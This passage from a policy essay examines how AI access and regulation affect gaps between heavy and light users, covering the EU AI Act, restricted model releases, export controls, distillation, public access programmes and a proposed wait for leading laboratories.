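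Officials can loosen limits like these as they gain confidence in AI. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. But a physician's licence remains valuable as long as the law requires a physician to check the AI's work, so part of the gain from the AI goes to physicians who may hardly use it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of users

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate rules for developers and for "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use AI in their work. Only some of the deployers' duties were in force by December 2026.

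| What deployers must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason | In force since February 2025 |
| Take steps to make sure staff know enough about the AI they use | Began in February 2025, but the European Commission later proposed softening it |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed | In force since August 2026 |
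| In high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, follow the supplier's instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Originally due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 |

The Act regulates how organisations use AI, not how much they use. A software company could run 10,000 agents without any high-risk duties, while a small recruitment agency would have to meet those duties if it used a single AI system to rank job applicants. The Act may therefore slow the use of AI in hiring, but it does little to limit a heavy user's general lead.

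Compliance can also favour large firms. Sharp and colleagues point out that multinationals can absorb the cost of following different rules in different countries more easily than smaller competitors can. Suppose legal advice, record-keeping and staff training cost a recruitment agency €50,000 a year, whatever its size. An agency with 5 recruiters would pay €10,000 per recruiter, and one with 500 would pay €100. The small agency might decide not to use AI at all.

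When a rule requires a person to check every decision, its cost grows with the number of decisions. It burdens heavy users most, as in the first stage of Utah's pilot. Lawmakers who wanted to slow heavy users without driving out small firms could use more rules of this kind and fewer with a large fixed cost. The AI Act also makes some allowance for small firms. Its maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

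### Models that money can't buy

Access to the best AI sometimes depends on permission rather than price. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

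The public got a model of the same class two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But the strongest version remained restricted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1 in September. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is also available only to organisations Anthropic has verified, though it costs the same per token as Fable 5.2.

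Lacking access to Mythos probably matters little for most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. The important differences are in cybersecurity and biology, where Fable passes many requests to weaker models. A bank with access to Mythos may find and fix a flaw that a small software company misses, even if both can afford the same number of tokens.

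Restricting access to a model gives the chosen organisations only a temporary lead if open-weight models soon gain similar abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A company without access to Mythos could therefore face attackers using a capable model before it had finished securing its own software.

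The same approach could spread to work where the danger is less obvious. OpenAI requires approval to use a version of GPT-6 Astra set up for legal work. If large law firms got approval months before small ones, they could gain clients and experience with the model, and they might keep both after everyone else had access.

Governments can also take a model away from its users, as US export controls did with Fable for nearly three weeks in June 2026. This affected all of Fable's customers, so it may have briefly narrowed the gap between them and people who used other models. The loss would have been small for a firm that could switch its agents to an OpenAI model and much larger for one that had built its whole process around Fable.

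Export controls would be more likely to entrench a gap if they cut off only some customers. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might allow companies to sell only weakened agents abroad, while domestic customers still got the best ones. A skilled designer in Nairobi could then be unable to match a competitor in New York, however much she practised or paid.

### Should rivals be able to copy a stronger model?

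AI developers can catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. Their model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, and they don't have to repeat all the research that produced them. AI companies also distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

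It is uncertain how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Stopping distillation would probably slow the spread of AI to ordinary users, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In Gan's model of rival developers, followers take six and a half months to close half the gap with a leader that stands still. If a ban halved the rate at which they catch up, they would need about 13 months. Open-weight models would then fall further behind, and leading companies could charge high prices for longer.

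Distillation may also help explain why the price of advanced AI has fallen so fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest scores on the science test, but by a factor of only 1.7 for those with the lowest. They suggest that developers may use distillation more for the most capable models.

There are still reasons to restrict copying. A company that expects rivals to copy its model within months may invest less in the next one, and a copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse. A ban on copying only dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would be easier to justify, but a rival can't easily copy a model's general skill without also copying some of those abilities.

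### Ways to widen access

Some proposals would give everyone a basic amount of AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) argues that every person, business and country needs its own "slice of compute", and cites the company's free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT as one way to provide it. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people could afford better ones. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch.

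A public programme could equalise adoption much more cheaply than intensity of use. Buying a $20-a-month subscription for 10 million people would cost $2.4 billion a year. The same money would cover only about 28,000 people at the rate Ramp's top firms spend.

Even free AI doesn't reach everyone. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent, according to Bengio and colleagues. People may lack a good connection, a suitable device or a tool that works well in their language, or may not know what to use it for.

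Axios compares this divide with electricity in the United States, which in 1930 reached nearly 90 per cent of city homes but only about 10 per cent of farms. Private companies saw little profit in wiring remote farms, and the gap closed only after years of federal loans. Using AI is harder than switching on a lamp, because a new subscriber still has to work out what to ask for.

Training could help narrow the gap. The US Department of Labor published a national AI literacy framework in February 2026, and in June several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, helped raise $500 million for a retraining programme called RAISE US. At $5,000 a person, that would train 100,000 people, a tiny part of the American workforce. But good training can cost less. In the ten-week experiment with start-ups, studying examples of how other companies used AI produced a large difference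 in revenue.

Competition policy could make both AI companies and their largest customers easier to challenge. If a shopping platform accepted only its own agent, for example, a small retailer couldn't use a better agent there. Rules that required platforms to accept rival agents on equal terms would help newcomers compete and make it easier for customers to leave an AI supplier that raised its prices.

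Sharp and colleagues also consider limiting how powerful a user's agents can be and redistributing computing, but warn that these measures could hold back innovation or divert resources from valuable large projects. Governments that act early may not know which inequalities will matter, while those that wait may find the heaviest users already too established to challenge.

### Would slowing the leading laboratories help?

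If the best AI improved more slowly, lighter users would have more time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. That November, he outlined legislation for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

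His main concern is safety, but the wait could also affect the gap between users. Suppose a laboratory that now produces a much stronger model every six months had to wait an extra 75 days each time. If users' best practice then improved more slowly in proportion, its growth rate in the catch-up model would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The gap would settle at 1.5 instead of 1.7 if copying was fast, and at 6 instead of 8 if it was slow. The wait would have less effect if users were still learning what existing models could do.

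David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself, often from new competitors. Anthropic can afford lawyers, safety researchers and months of testing, but a new company might not be able to. Investors might also stop funding challengers if a government could block their most ambitious model.

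One reply is that the law would apply to the leading laboratories, so Anthropic would have to follow it long before a small start-up did. The proposed wait would also delay the leaders. A follower that was four months behind and free to keep working could make up half to three quarters of that lag in 60 to 90 days. A company trying to protect its lead would seem to have little reason to ask for this.

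The accusation is more convincing for the other requirements. A challenger would have to start meeting them just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders, and officials might rely on the established laboratories to tell them which training was risky. The government could reduce this danger by paying for the tests, setting deadlines for its decisions, and publishing its reasons whenever it blocked a model.

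### Which measures help people catch up?

Some measures change the catch-up rate directly, while others narrow the gap by slowing the leaders.

| Measure | Probable effect on the catch-up rate | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models | Raises it | Whether people know how to use them |
| Open-weight models | Raises it | How far behind they are |
| Practical training | Raises it | Whether it reaches light users and suits their work |
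| Equal access to platforms | Raises it | Whether governments enforce it |
| Utah's limits on prescribing | Little effect, but holds leaders back | Whether competitors can get approval quickly |
| High fixed compliance costs | Lowers it for small firms | Whether small firms get exemptions or help |
| Restricted releases | Lowers it in fields such as cybersecurity | How soon open-weight models gain the same abilities |
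| Export controls | Lowers it for customers who lose access | Whether everyone loses access or only some |
| A ban on distillation | Lowers it | How much followers rely on distillation |
| A wait at leading laboratories | Little direct effect, but slows the leaders | Whether other developers have to wait too |

Training people to use AI is probably the best way for governments to help others catch up with heavy users faster, because most people in rich countries already have access to cheap AI but many use it only lightly. Open-weight models matter more for protecting users from high prices and sudden loss of access. Voters who block data centres might slow the leaders, but they could also make computing scarcer and more expensive for everyone else.

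Several measures that lower the catch-up rate have good safety reasons. A government may reasonably accept a wider gap in hacking ability for six months while companies repair their software. It could limit the unfairness by making sure that small hospitals, local utilities and volunteer software projects get the restricted model, or at least the fixes it produces, as early as large banks do.
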